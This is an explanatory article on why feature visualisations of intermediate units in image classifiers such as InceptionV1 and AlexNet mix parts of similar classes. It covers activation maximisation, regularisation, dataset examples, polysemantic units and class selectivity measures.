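# Why feature visualisations of intermediate layers in image networks blend similar classes

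## How image networks are built and how a unit is visualised

Feature visualisation is a method for studying a trained neural network by generating images that make a chosen part of it respond strongly. That part is usually a single unit, which is one scalar output inside the network. A program starts with an image and alters it in small steps until the unit responds strongly. The finished image is evidence of what the unit responds to. In a network that sorts photographs into classes, each unit in the last layer scores one labelled class, and an image made for the "bell pepper" unit typically contains pieces of bell pepper. Units in the middle of the network have no label, and an image made for one of them often contains recognisable parts of several classes, such as different breeds of dog or different kinds of ball.

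There are several possible explanations for these blended pictures. In some, the unit itself responds to everything in the picture, while in others the blend comes from the procedure that made the picture. Comparing them requires understanding how an image classifier computes its scores and how the optimisation works.

### One image through a small classifier

Stanford CS231n's course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, use a very small example, a network that takes a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and outputs ten class scores. The image is a block of numbers 32 wide, 32 high and 3 deep, with one level each for red, green and blue.

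The first operation is convolution. A filter is a small block of learned weights, say 5 by 5 by 3, which has 75 weights plus a single number called the bias. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, sums the products and adds the bias. Sliding the filter over the whole image gives a grid of responses called a channel. Padding the image with a two-pixel border of zeros keeps the grid at 32 by 32. The same weights apply at every position, so a filter that responds to a horizontal edge in one corner also responds to one in the opposite corner. Twelve filters give twelve channels, so the output is a 32 by 32 by 12 block. In a convolutional layer, the word "unit" usually means a whole channel.

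The next step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces each negative response with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Without a non-linear step like this, any stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear function of the pixels.

Pooling then shrinks each channel by replacing every small region with its maximum or average. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a four-by-four grid with the rows 1 1 2 4, 5 6 7 8, 3 2 1 0 and 1 2 3 4. Taking the maximum of each two-by-two block leaves the rows 6 8 and 3 4. This discards three quarters of the numbers and the exact position of each maximum, which also affects the visualisations. After pooling, the example image is 16 by 16 by 12.

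Last, a fully connected layer computes ten class scores, each a weighted sum of all 3,072 remaining numbers. The softmax function can turn these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the weights so that the scores agree with the labels on the training images.

Practical classifiers repeat the sequence of convolution, ReLU and pooling many times before computing the scores. The layers between the pixels and the scores are called intermediate layers, and their units are hidden units. The labels constrain only the final scores and don't specify what each hidden unit should respond to, so a hidden unit can end up responding to any combination of things that helps the layers above it.

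How much of the image can affect a given response? In the first convolutional layer the answer is a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, the receptive field of that response. After the pooling step it is 6 by 6, and a second layer of 5-by-5 filters would bring it to 14 by 14. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general rule for a simple chain of $L$ layers:

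$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its window moves at a time. Each stride above one enlarges the contribution of every later layer, so receptive fields grow quickly with depth. The pixels inside a receptive field do not all have equal influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that this influence follows a Gaussian distribution and that the effective area is only a fraction of the theoretical one.

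### ImageNet and four networks

Most of the networks in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition that began in 2010 and made the collection a standard benchmark. The usual training set has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. According to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016), the classes follow WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns, and range from "sandwich" and "vase" to "leopard" and "sea snake".

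Many of the thousand classes are breeds of dog. The 2012 competition had a separate task for telling breeds apart. *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013), a report on one of the entries, notes that people without expert knowledge often find this hard too. Different breeds of husky look nearly the same, and photographs of a single breed can vary widely. A network trained on these labels therefore has to learn a lot about muzzles, ears and fur, and much of what it learns about one breed will help it recognise another.

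Four networks recur in the evidence:

- AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the 2012 competition with the correct class missing from its five best guesses on 16% of images, against 26% for the runner-up.
- VGG, from the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, is a deeper chain of layers with small 3-by-3 filters.
- InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, applies filters of several sizes side by side within each block and stacks the resulting channels.
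- ResNet, from Microsoft Research Asia, adds the input of each block to its output, an arrangement that makes much deeper networks trainable.

Araujo and colleagues calculated that a unit in the final grid of responses has a receptive field 195 pixels across in one standard version of AlexNet, 212 in the 16-layer VGG and 483 in the 50-layer ResNet. Input images are commonly 224 pixels wide, so the theoretical field in ResNet is larger than the whole image. A unit halfway through AlexNet or VGG covers only part of the image.

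According to Li and colleagues, convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers, a different design, have led since 2021. Most of the work on blended pictures dates from the convolutional period.

### Activation maximisation

The basic technique comes from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They observed that looking only through a dataset for the images that most activate a unit is needlessly restrictive, and that one can search for whatever possible input activates the unit most. They called this activation maximisation. Their networks were small and had learned without labels, from 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12 patches of natural images. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the technique to convolutional classifiers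 trained on ImageNet and made one picture per class. They remarked that a single picture captured different aspects of a class's appearance, so some mixing was already visible, though within one class.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the problem in this form:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

The image is $x$, the activation of the chosen unit is $a(x)$, and $R(x)$ is a regulariser, a penalty that grows as the image departs from what a natural image should look like. The solution $x^*$ is the image for which the difference is largest. No formula gives it directly for a deep network, so a program approaches it by gradient ascent:

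1. Start from an image of random noise. (Simonyan and colleagues started from zero, which for their network meant the average training image.)
2. Run the image through the network and read off the unit's activation.
3. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the rate at which the activation would rise if that value went up. Training uses the same calculation to change the weights. Here the weights stay frozen and only the image changes.
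4. Add a small multiple of this gradient to the image, and subtract a small multiple of the gradient of $R$.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the activation reaches a chosen level or after a set number of rounds.

A two-pixel image is enough to show one step of gradient ascent. Suppose the unit computes $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$, there is no regulariser, and the image starts at $(0.1, 0.1)$, where $f = 0.1$. The gradient is $(2, -1)$, so raising the first pixel or lowering the second increases $f$. With a step size of 0.1, the image moves to $(0.1 + 0.2,\ 0.1 - 0.1) = (0.3, 0.0)$, and $f$ rises from 0.1 to 0.6.

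Every further step adds another 0.5, so the problem has no solution unless something bounds the image. With the penalty $R = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the ascent converges to $(1, -0.5)$, which is half the unit's weights, $(2, -1)$. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image to a fixed overall size after each step instead of using a penalty, and they likewise noted that the best input for any first-layer unit is proportional to its filter. The ascent can also get stuck. If it starts at $(0.1, 0.5)$, the weighted sum is negative, so the ReLU's output and gradient are both zero and the image never changes. Maximising the sum before the non-linearity, as Erhan and colleagues did, avoids this.

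This shortcut doesn't work for deeper units, whose activation can in principle have many separate peaks. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images per unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. On larger patches, of 20 by 20 pixels, the results no longer agreed, and the researchers doubted that a higher unit in a network for large images would have a simple picture. Nguyen and colleagues report that in later networks, different random starting images again often lead to similar results, even for units that respond to quite distinct kinds of input. Agreement between runs is therefore poor evidence that a unit has only one kind of preferred input.

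### Choosing what to maximise

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes several quantities that "the activation of the unit" can mean. One is the response of a channel at a single position. Only pixels inside that position's receptive field then have any gradient, so the picture is a patch. Another is the sum or average of the channel over all positions, which Olah and colleagues used for most of their images. The pattern can then appear anywhere and usually appears many times. Each position contributes separately to the total, so the objective does not require two regions of the image to show the same thing.

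A whole layer can also be the target. The DeepDream pictures of 2015 came from maximising the squared responses of all the channels in a layer together, which exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to.

A visualisation of a labelled class can maximise either the class's score or the probability that softmax derives from it. Simonyan and colleagues chose the score, because lowering the other classes' scores is enough to raise the probability, and maximising the probability gave them poor pictures. Olah and colleagues also got poor pictures from the probability, but mention another possible reason, that gradient ascent through the softmax is harder.

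Maximising a class score or a unit's activation does not penalise images that also activate other units. An image made for the "hartebeest" class is likely to activate the "impala" unit strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the target unit may not be the most active one in its layer. Applying a softmax across the layer would favour images that activate only the target unit. Without the softmax, an image shows what activates a unit, which can differ considerably from what distinguishes it from other units in the layer.

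### Why the raw result is noise

Without a regulariser, the loop raises the activation but produces a useless picture. Nguyen and colleagues show the result for the "bell pepper" unit of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but a person sees coloured static. A 224-by-224 colour image consists of about 150,000 numbers, and the gradient adjusts each one separately. Natural photographs make up a minute share of the possible combinations of these numbers, and many tiny changes that never occur together in a photograph can each add a little to the activation.

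The structure of the network also contributes. The gradient picks up a checkerboard pattern when it passes backwards through pooling or through a convolution that skips positions. Olah and colleagues consider this an important part of the cause, though they say they do not fully understand the effect. They also relate the effect to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

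Simonyan and colleagues limited only the overall size of the pixel values. Olah and colleagues sort later, stronger methods into families. Frequency penalties penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, but this suppresses real edges as well as noise. Random transformations shift, turn or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes can build up. Learned priors restrict the search to images that a second network, trained on photographs, can produce. The results look the most realistic, but it becomes unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the prior.

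Researchers often combine these methods. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several regularisers meant to work together. Olah and colleagues used random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and small changes of scale over 2,560 steps. They also adjusted the image's spatial frequencies instead of its individual pixels, which further reduces noise.

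Even good hand-made regularisers mostly improve small-scale texture and colour. They make the bell pepper picture recognisable, but it may still show several fragments of pepper scattered over the image. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the network never learned the shape of a whole pepper or whether changing pixels one by one just makes fragments easier to produce. With hidden units, it is also unclear whether what a picture shows comes from the unit or from the method, and there is no label to compare the picture with.

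### Real images as an alternative

Dataset examples are real images, so they require no optimisation. In the method described in the lecture slides of Georgia Tech's *Deep Learning*, one picks a layer and a channel, runs many images through the network and records the channel's values. The images or image patches with the highest values become the unit's examples, and the top nine are commonly shown. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), an early study of intermediate layers, also used real images, and projected a hidden unit's response back onto the pixels responsible for it.

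Olah and colleagues put dataset examples on the same scale as the regularisers, at the strictest end, because each image must be an actual photograph. Dataset examples can also cover the whole range of a unit's responses, including moderate ones, whereas optimisation usually gives one extreme case.

The photographs that most activate a unit do not isolate what it responds to. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes a channel whose top images all show a dog with a tennis ball. The unit may respond to the dog, the ball or both, and the photographs alone cannot show which. An optimised image can, at least in principle, because it should contain only what raises the activation. The dataset may also lack the most informative images, and the top nine may all be of one kind even if several kinds activate the unit.

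Researchers can therefore use each kind of evidence to check the other. If the optimised picture for a hidden unit mixes a dog's muzzle with a ball, they can search the dataset to see whether dogs without balls, and balls without dogs, also activate the unit.

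## What the pictures of hidden units show, layer by layer

Ludwig Schubert, one of the three researchers behind *Feature Visualization*, compiled *Feature Visualization — Appendix*, a catalogue of optimised pictures for every channel in InceptionV1's nine blocks. The blocks, in order, are 3a, 3b, 4a to 4e, 5a and 5b, and the catalogue has a short comment on each. Units are labelled by block and channel, so 4a:143 is channel 143 of block 4a.

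### InceptionV1, from textures to collages

The pictures for 3a show textures. Receptive fields in this block are small, so a channel's picture looks like one pattern tiled across the canvas. In 3b the textures are more complex but still local. Several classes may share a texture, but a picture of texture alone has no recognisable object parts, so it can't be a blend of classes in the sense used here.

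Parts of objects first appear in 4a, which follows a pooling step. Schubert's labels for this block include birds, bookshelves, dog eyes and "text, rivets", a pair with little in common beyond small, regular shapes. Block 4b has units for billiard balls, buildings and trees, and the pictures begin to include surroundings. The tree unit's picture has sky behind the tree and ground below it. A second object in a picture can therefore be context that usually accompanies the first. The 4c unit for dogs on leashes is similar, since photographs often show dogs and leashes together.

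Layer 4c also has units for wheels, houses and palm trees. For this layer, the catalogue recommends looking at pictures made for a single position as well as for the whole channel, because a mixture in a single-position picture is harder to explain as two separate images in the same frame.

Units in 4d are more specialised. Schubert picks out units for snake heads, primates, restaurant dishes and a particular kind of animal snout. This is the first block where he notes units that respond to several unrelated concepts, and he advises checking them against dataset examples. In 4e, many units either distinguish particular animal species or respond to several things that usually look alike. One unit responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros, and another to both turtle shells and fretted instruments.

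The blended classes may be similar in both meaning and appearance, like two breeds of dog, or only in outline, like a satellite dish and a sombrero. The labels constrain only the final scores, so the middle layers need not keep the dish and the sombrero apart.

The pictures for 5a are harder to read, although the units often respond to quite specific things, such as candles, brass instruments or traffic lights. The catalogue describes the pictures for 5b, the last block before the class scores, as "mostly nonsensical collages". Identifying a subject there usually takes several varied pictures plus dataset examples. The pictures therefore get easier to name up to about 4c, which the catalogue calls the most rewarding block to explore, and then harder again as the units get closer to the labelled classes.

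All of these observations come from informal inspection. The catalogue gives no counts, and nobody checked whether a second person would describe the pictures the same way.

### A dog's head that is mostly fur, and a unit for balls

Block 4a already has a unit whose picture is misleading. The ordinary optimised picture for 4a:143 shows two eyes under downward-curving edges, and a viewer could reasonably conclude that the unit detects the top of a dog's head. *Feature Visualization* describes optimising several pictures at once, with an added term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward. The pictures had fur in common, which broadly matched the dataset examples. Those examples included a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

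The spoon is better evidence than any of the optimised pictures, because it activates the unit without having a head or belonging to an animal. The extra term is known to sometimes add unrelated details, and the researchers give eyes as an example, so eyes in one of these pictures would mean little. A picture without eyes is more informative, since it shows that the unit can respond strongly without them.

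Further up the network, unit 5a:9 responds to balls. With the same extra term, the optimisation produced several types of ball that look quite different, but the pictures don't separate the types cleanly. The term only makes the pictures differ from one another, and those differences need not match the divisions between real objects, such as footballs, golf balls and tennis balls. We can't tell from the pictures alone whether the unit responds to a single property, such as roundness, or to several separate kinds of ball.

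A third unit, 4e:55, responds to cats, foxes and cars, which are much harder to describe as a single idea than fur or balls.

### Hidden units in AlexNet

A second set of pictures comes from CaffeNet, the version of AlexNet mentioned earlier. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones: fc6 and fc7, with 4,096 hidden units each, and fc8, with the 1,000 class units. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, made pictures for example units in all eight layers. They wanted a separate picture of each facet of a unit, meaning each distinct kind of image that activates it. For each hidden unit, they took the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated it most, sorted them into ten groups by how the network represented them, and started one optimisation from an average image of each group.

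In layers 1 and 2, the pictures of a given unit hardly differed. From layer 3 they differed first in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects. In higher layers, the pictures of one unit could range from a close-up of an ostrich's face to a pair of ostriches in the distance. Most pictures for convolutional units still showed a single, centred object. Pictures for units in fully connected layers more often contained several objects, as earlier work had also found.

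Hidden units in fc6 and fc7 often seemed to combine very different high-level concepts, which Nguyen and colleagues believed was a new finding. Their main example is unit 22 in fc6, whose picture looks like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 images that activated it most included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, so the researchers suggested that the best description might be "something underwater". If so, the unit responds to one abstract concept, and its picture looks like a hybrid only because an underwater scene has to have something in it.

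The reading fits the top 15 images well, but it fails further down the ranking. The groups drawn from the top 1,000 images included bells, human faces and trucks. Optimisation that started from the average of a group of faces, or of cars, still produced much the same turtle in goggles. The researchers therefore considered a second reading, in which the unit responds to a rounded outline vaguely like a pair of goggles. Most of the images contained a shape like this, at various sizes.

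The researchers tried to decide between the readings by tracing the unit's response back to individual pixels, using two methods. Zeiler and Fergus's projection gave results that were too noisy to interpret. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a unit's activation among the units below it, layer by layer, until it reaches the image, highlighted the outlines of turtles, sharks and divers, but also those of a metal bell, people's heads and car wheels. This would be expected if the unit responds to a shape, but it is also compatible with a unit that responds to each of these objects separately. The researchers concluded that it was unclear what the unit detects.

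Another unit in fc6, number 461, gave a yellow dog combined with a bathtub, even when the optimisation started from images as different as a photocopier or a truck. Such blends are therefore unlikely to be accidents of the starting image. Some units in fc7 also gave the same picture from every starting point, but it showed a single thing, such as an arch or a quail-like bird. The pictures can still be incomplete. No version of the turtle in goggles contained a bell or a truck, although photographs of both were among the unit's top 1,000.

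The pictures of class units in fc8 blended classes less. For the "restaurant" unit, the facets were dining rooms by day, dining rooms at night and close-ups of food, all of which fit the label. However, a clean picture does not guarantee that a unit responds to only one class. The "ostrich" unit also responded strongly to real images of leopards and lizards, yet optimisation that started from an average of images of other animals usually produced ostriches.

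AlexNet and InceptionV1 have different designs, but their visualisations follow the same general pattern from layer to layer. Those of the early layers contain almost no blends, those of the middle layers contain recognisable parts and objects, and the strangest mixtures appear in the last hidden layers before the class scores.

### How often it happens

Nearly all of these units were chosen as examples. Nguyen and his colleagues say they picked the pictures by hand to show the variety of the units. Units 4a:143 and 5a:9 come from an article on making better visualisations, where they illustrate what the method can do. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), a critical study of feature visualisation, quotes a warning by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that units like the hand-picked ones "may be the exception rather than the rule".

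One way to avoid hand-picking units is to take whichever come first. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) shows the first few filters of each convolutional layer in two VGG networks. The first layer gave coloured edges and blobs, and the patterns grew more complex with depth, as elsewhere. Some resembled objects or parts of objects, but most had no obvious meaning. The results for AlexNet were much the same. In an unselected sample, then, the usual picture from a deep convolutional layer may be a complicated pattern that is hard to identify, rather than a clear object or a clear blend of two. This could be partly because the regularisers of 2016 were weaker than later ones.

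Measuring how often blending occurs would require drawing hidden units at random from each layer, making an optimised picture for each, and having several people independently record which pictures contain recognisable parts of two or more classes. No such count seems to exist for any network, including in work from 2025 and 2026. Researchers who say blending happens often are relying on their impressions from looking at many pictures.

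In related work, researchers have counted how many units respond to several unrelated things in real images. Such units are called polysemantic. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) examined an 18-layer ResNet that classifies photographs of places by scene type, using images in which people had marked every object, part and colour. For each unit in the last convolutional layer, they took the 0.5% of image positions with the highest activation and searched for the combination of labels, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that best matched those positions. One unit that an earlier method had labelled "bullring" responded to baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and several other sports grounds, but not to football fields.

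They then inspected a random sample of 128 units by eye. In 88 of them (69%), the labels formed a meaningful combination. The other 31% of units responded to at least some unrelated things. Fifty of the 88 had clearly related labels, such as kinds of tower. Another 28 had labels that looked unrelated but shared a visual property. One unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", all of which have vertical rails, a feature the dataset had no label for. The remaining 10 responded to a narrower version of one concept, such as water that isn't blue.

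This is the best available figure. The 28 units are the most interesting part of it because they look like jumbles when listed as class names, yet a single visual property explains each one. The figure has clear limits, though. It comes from one layer of one network trained on scenes, and the researchers used their own judgement to separate related from unrelated. Their formulas also matched the units only loosely, with an average overlap of 0.099, where 1 is perfect, up from 0.059 for single labels.

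The figure also depends heavily on which activations are examined. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) extended the approach from the highest activations to the whole range of a unit's activity. It found that about 85% of units were polysemantic and only about 15% responded to related concepts at every level of activation. An optimised picture corresponds to the extreme top of the range, so the lower figure, based on the highest activations alone, is more relevant here.

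*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) reports some degree of polysemanticity in most of the units analysed in a layer near the end of InceptionV3, a later relative of InceptionV1. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) states that single units in modern networks frequently respond to several unrelated concepts, and gives an example from DINOv2, a vision transformer, but it does not count blended pictures either.

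The closest thing to a survey is *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025), which scores every channel in the last two stages of a 50-layer ResNet by whether its 50 most activating image patches fall into distinct groups. The last stage scored higher, with a median above three quarters of the scores in the stage before it. That would agree with the impression that mixing increases with depth, but the result should be treated with caution. The main measure of how well the score separates real units from chance is given as 0.599 in the text but 0.987 in the table, and the ranking of units changes considerably with the number of patches. One of the three chance baselines is also doubtful. It rotates all the patch representations together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged and so cannot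 remove the grouping it is meant to remove.

Even a reliable count of polysemantic units would not give the number of blended pictures. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the picture of such a unit may show only one of its concepts or may show them together. For example, the picture of channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of the paper's ResNet shows parts of both digital clocks and cauliflowers. The picture may also be unrecognisable, as it was for a unit in the InceptionV3 study that responds to apples, sports scenes and net-like patterns. Conversely, a unit with a single criterion can produce a blend, as the fur unit might if its picture included the ears of one breed and the muzzle of another.

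Blended pictures occur regularly in the upper blocks of InceptionV1 and in fc6 and fc7 of AlexNet, but are absent or rare in the first layers. No published work supports putting a percentage on how often they occur.

### Four explanations

The examples so far suggest four different reasons why parts of several classes might appear in one picture.

1. The classes share a feature, and the unit responds to that feature. Fur is an example, and so are vertical rails. Optimisation produces the feature, and fragments of whichever classes usually have it come along. If this is right, an object from none of those classes should activate the unit as long as it has the feature, as the spoon does.

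2. The unit is a union over cases. Earlier units detect several versions of a thing separately, say a golf ball by its dimples and a tennis ball by its seam, and the unit responds to any of them. The cases belong together, but no single visual property runs through them all. The evidence for a union would be in the weights, as separate sets of connections leading into the unit.

3. The unit responds to unrelated features. Digital clocks and cauliflowers are a plausible example. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes another, a unit in the PyTorch version of InceptionV1, which differs from the original, that seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles. A common proposal is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them. The separate connections would look much like those of a union,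 and the difference is whether the things they detect have anything to do with each other.

4. The optimisation makes the mixture. The unit responds to several kinds of image, but nothing in the objective specifies which kind to draw. Nguyen and colleagues proposed that different areas of the canvas then develop towards different kinds, so that fragments of all of them end up in one picture. If so, a different method should be able to produce separate, coherent pictures for the same unit.

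The first three claims are about the unit, and at most one of them can be true for any given pair of classes. The fourth is about the picture and can be true alongside any of them. Suppose a unit's activation rises by 3 for a dog's face and by 2 for a ball. An image with both then raises it by 5, so gradient ascent will tend to include both, even if no photograph in the dataset does. The unit responds to each of them, but the combination comes from the optimisation.

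Unit 22 in fc6 could be a case of any of these. If it detects the goggle-shaped outline, it responds to a shared feature. If it combines separate detectors for turtles, divers and sharks, it is a union, and if it also combines detectors for bells and trucks, it responds to unrelated features. In each case, the optimisation may still have put the goggles on the turtle.

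## Which classes of real images drive a hidden unit

An optimised picture of a hidden unit depends partly on the method used to make it, so it is useful to check the picture against the unit's responses to photographs, which don't depend on that method. If the picture mixes two breeds of dog, photographs of both breeds should activate the unit, and a labelled dataset is enough to test this. The network's mistakes are also informative, because two classes it often confuses probably produce similar activity inside it.

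### Mistakes stay within families of classes

Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, collected the errors that publicly available networks made on ImageNet's validation images. They arranged the errors in a confusion matrix, a grid that counts how often a network mistook each class for each other class, and ordered the 1,000 classes so that similar ones were next to each other. More than 98% of the errors fell into two blocks, one for natural objects, such as animals and plants, and one for artefacts, such as vehicles and devices. If errors were random, two blocks of equal size would contain about half of them.

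Each block contains smaller blocks of similar classes, and most of the errors lie within these smaller blocks. Ordering the classes by WordNet gave the same groups, although the networks were trained with only 1,000 separate labels and without WordNet's hierarchy. The grouping presumably comes from how the photographs look.

Larger groups also appear earlier in training. When the researchers trained AlexNet, the two large blocks were visible after one pass through the training images, and smaller groups emerged in the second. By the end, most remaining errors were between close neighbours. The layers follow a similar order. Alsallakh and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's output. Each classifier scores every class by a weighted sum of that layer's responses. The early layers were enough to separate broad groups nearly as well as the finished network does, while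 narrow groups required deeper layers. The paper gives no layer-by-layer figures for this result.

InceptionV1 is deeper than AlexNet and better at telling apart similar classes, such as dog breeds, but it does worse on some visually simple classes, such as "ping-pong ball". A classifier that used InceptionV1's intermediate layers was more accurate on these simple classes than the network's own final scores.

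The researchers also used the hierarchy to train AlexNet. They added temporary branches to its convolutional layers and trained each branch to sort images into groups, with three broad groups at the first layer and more at later layers. They removed the branches after training. The correct class was then missing from the top five guesses on 13.0% of images, compared with 19.6% for the standard network. Sorting by group evidently suits these layers, but the branches also send a training signal straight to the early layers, so other groupings might have helped too.

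### Why shared features come first

A small example shows why a network would learn features that don't distinguish between similar classes. Suppose one hidden unit, $D$, responds to dog muzzles and another, $C$, responds to curly coats. The last layer could compute

$$\text{poodle} = D + C, \qquad \text{Labrador} = D - C + 1$$

A photograph of a poodle with $D = 3$ and $C = 2$ scores 5 for poodle and 2 for Labrador. A photograph of a Labrador with $D = 3$ and $C = 0$ scores 3 for poodle and 4 for Labrador. The muzzle unit raises both scores equally, so it helps to rule out cars and teapots but not to choose between the breeds. Only the last layer has to separate the two breeds, and it can use a second feature to do so.

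Sharing also reduces the number of units needed. In principle, seven yes-or-no traits have enough combinations (128) to distinguish 100 breeds, whereas one detector per breed would take 100 units. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 channels for 1,000 classes, so it could not have one channel per class. This argument doesn't apply to fc6 and fc7, which have more units than there are classes.

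Training favours sharing in those layers as well. ImageNet has roughly 1,200 training photographs per class, so a unit for one breed has about 1,200 positive examples, while a unit for muzzles has about 120,000 if there are 100 breeds. Detecting muzzles correctly also removes many errors at once. This explanation is plausible rather than experimentally established, but it agrees with the order in which AlexNet learned the groups. If it is right, many hidden units should respond to whole families of classes, and the muzzle in such a unit's optimised picture could belong to any breed.

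### From broad groups to single units

Alsallakh and colleagues averaged each unit's responses over all the photographs of each class to find out which units respond to which groups of classes. They displayed the averages for a layer of InceptionV1 as a response map, with units as columns and classes as rows in WordNet order. A unit that responds to birds in general appears as a bright band across neighbouring rows.

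They ranked the units for a given group of images by dividing the lower quartile of a unit's responses to that group by the upper quartile of its responses to all other images. A ratio above 1 means that three quarters of the group's images activate the unit more strongly than three quarters of the rest do. No unit in the first inception block responded selectively to wheeled vehicles, but the highest-ranked units in the sixth block (4d in the labels used earlier) did.

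Classes within a group often shared shapes, poses and backgrounds. Shape and pose together distinguished birds, mammals and insects, while background helped distinguish fish and geological formations. Colours and some textures were common to classes from many groups. No unit responded clearly more to members of the "devices" group than to everything else.

Some units that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, and the researchers concluded that these units detect a pose that both groups share. If so, a visualisation with parts of a car and a dog could come from a unit that detects only that pose. But a unit with separate sets of connections for vehicles and mammals would produce the same two bands in the response map, so the map alone isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds of unit.

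A single class relies on several such features. The four units in the sixth block most relevant to "strawberry" responded to red objects, dotted objects, objects with bumps, and natural objects with a triangular outline, so none of them responded only to strawberries.

### A score for class selectivity

Researchers often summarise a unit's responses in a single number. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted one from neuroscience, the class selectivity index:

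$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation over all the other classes. For a channel, the activation on each image is first averaged over positions. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the index runs from 0, when every class activates the unit equally, to 1, when only one class activates it. The index is still used, for example in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024), which applies it to networks that learn without labels.

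A high value doesn't mean that a unit is specific to one class. Take a unit in an ImageNet network with a mean activation of 4.0 for tabby cats, 3.8 for Egyptian cats, 3.0 for foxes and 0.1 for each of the other 997 classes. The mean over the 999 classes other than tabby is

$$\frac{3.8 + 3.0 + 997 \times 0.1}{999} \approx 0.107$$

and the index is $(4.0 - 0.107)/(4.0 + 0.107) \approx 0.95$. On that number alone, it looks like a tabby detector, although Egyptian cats activate it almost as much. The two other strong classes barely affect an average over 999. Even a unit that responded at 4.0 to each of 100 dog breeds, and at 0.1 to everything else, would have an index of 0.78. The number of classes matters as well. With only seven other classes at 0.1 instead of 997, the cat unit's index would be 0.66, so values from a ten-class dataset and from ImageNet are not comparable.

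AlexNet has many units like this. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) computed the index for each unit's best and second-best classes. In fc7, the two averaged 0.848 and 0.831. Unit 0 in that layer scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw". Among the images that activated it most strongly, the most common class was "orangutan", at 14%.

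### The supposed object detectors

Gale and colleagues were testing an influential claim from *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) that networks trained only to classify scenes develop detectors for objects in their hidden layers. Zhou and colleagues measured each unit's precision, the share of its 60 most activating images in which people found the same object, and called the unit an object detector if its precision was more than 75%.

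Gale and colleagues applied this measure and several others to 5,210 units in conv5 (AlexNet's last convolutional layer), fc6 and fc7. They used the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, and relied on the class labels to identify what each photograph showed. The results depended heavily on the measure. Of the 2,239 units tested in fc7, 1,487 had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit responded more strongly to every photograph of one class than to every other photograph. The closest was an fc7 unit that 8% of the monarch butterfly photographs activated more than any photograph of another class did.

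Another monarch unit, number 1199 in fc6, had a selectivity index of 0.92, and 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most showed monarchs. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the set, and 72 monarchs didn't activate the unit at all. Lowering the threshold catches more monarchs but lets in many other images. The researchers report that, at the threshold that best balances missing monarchs against admitting other images, over 99% of the images above it were not monarchs. Someone who saw only the top nine images could therefore mistake the unit for a monarch detector.

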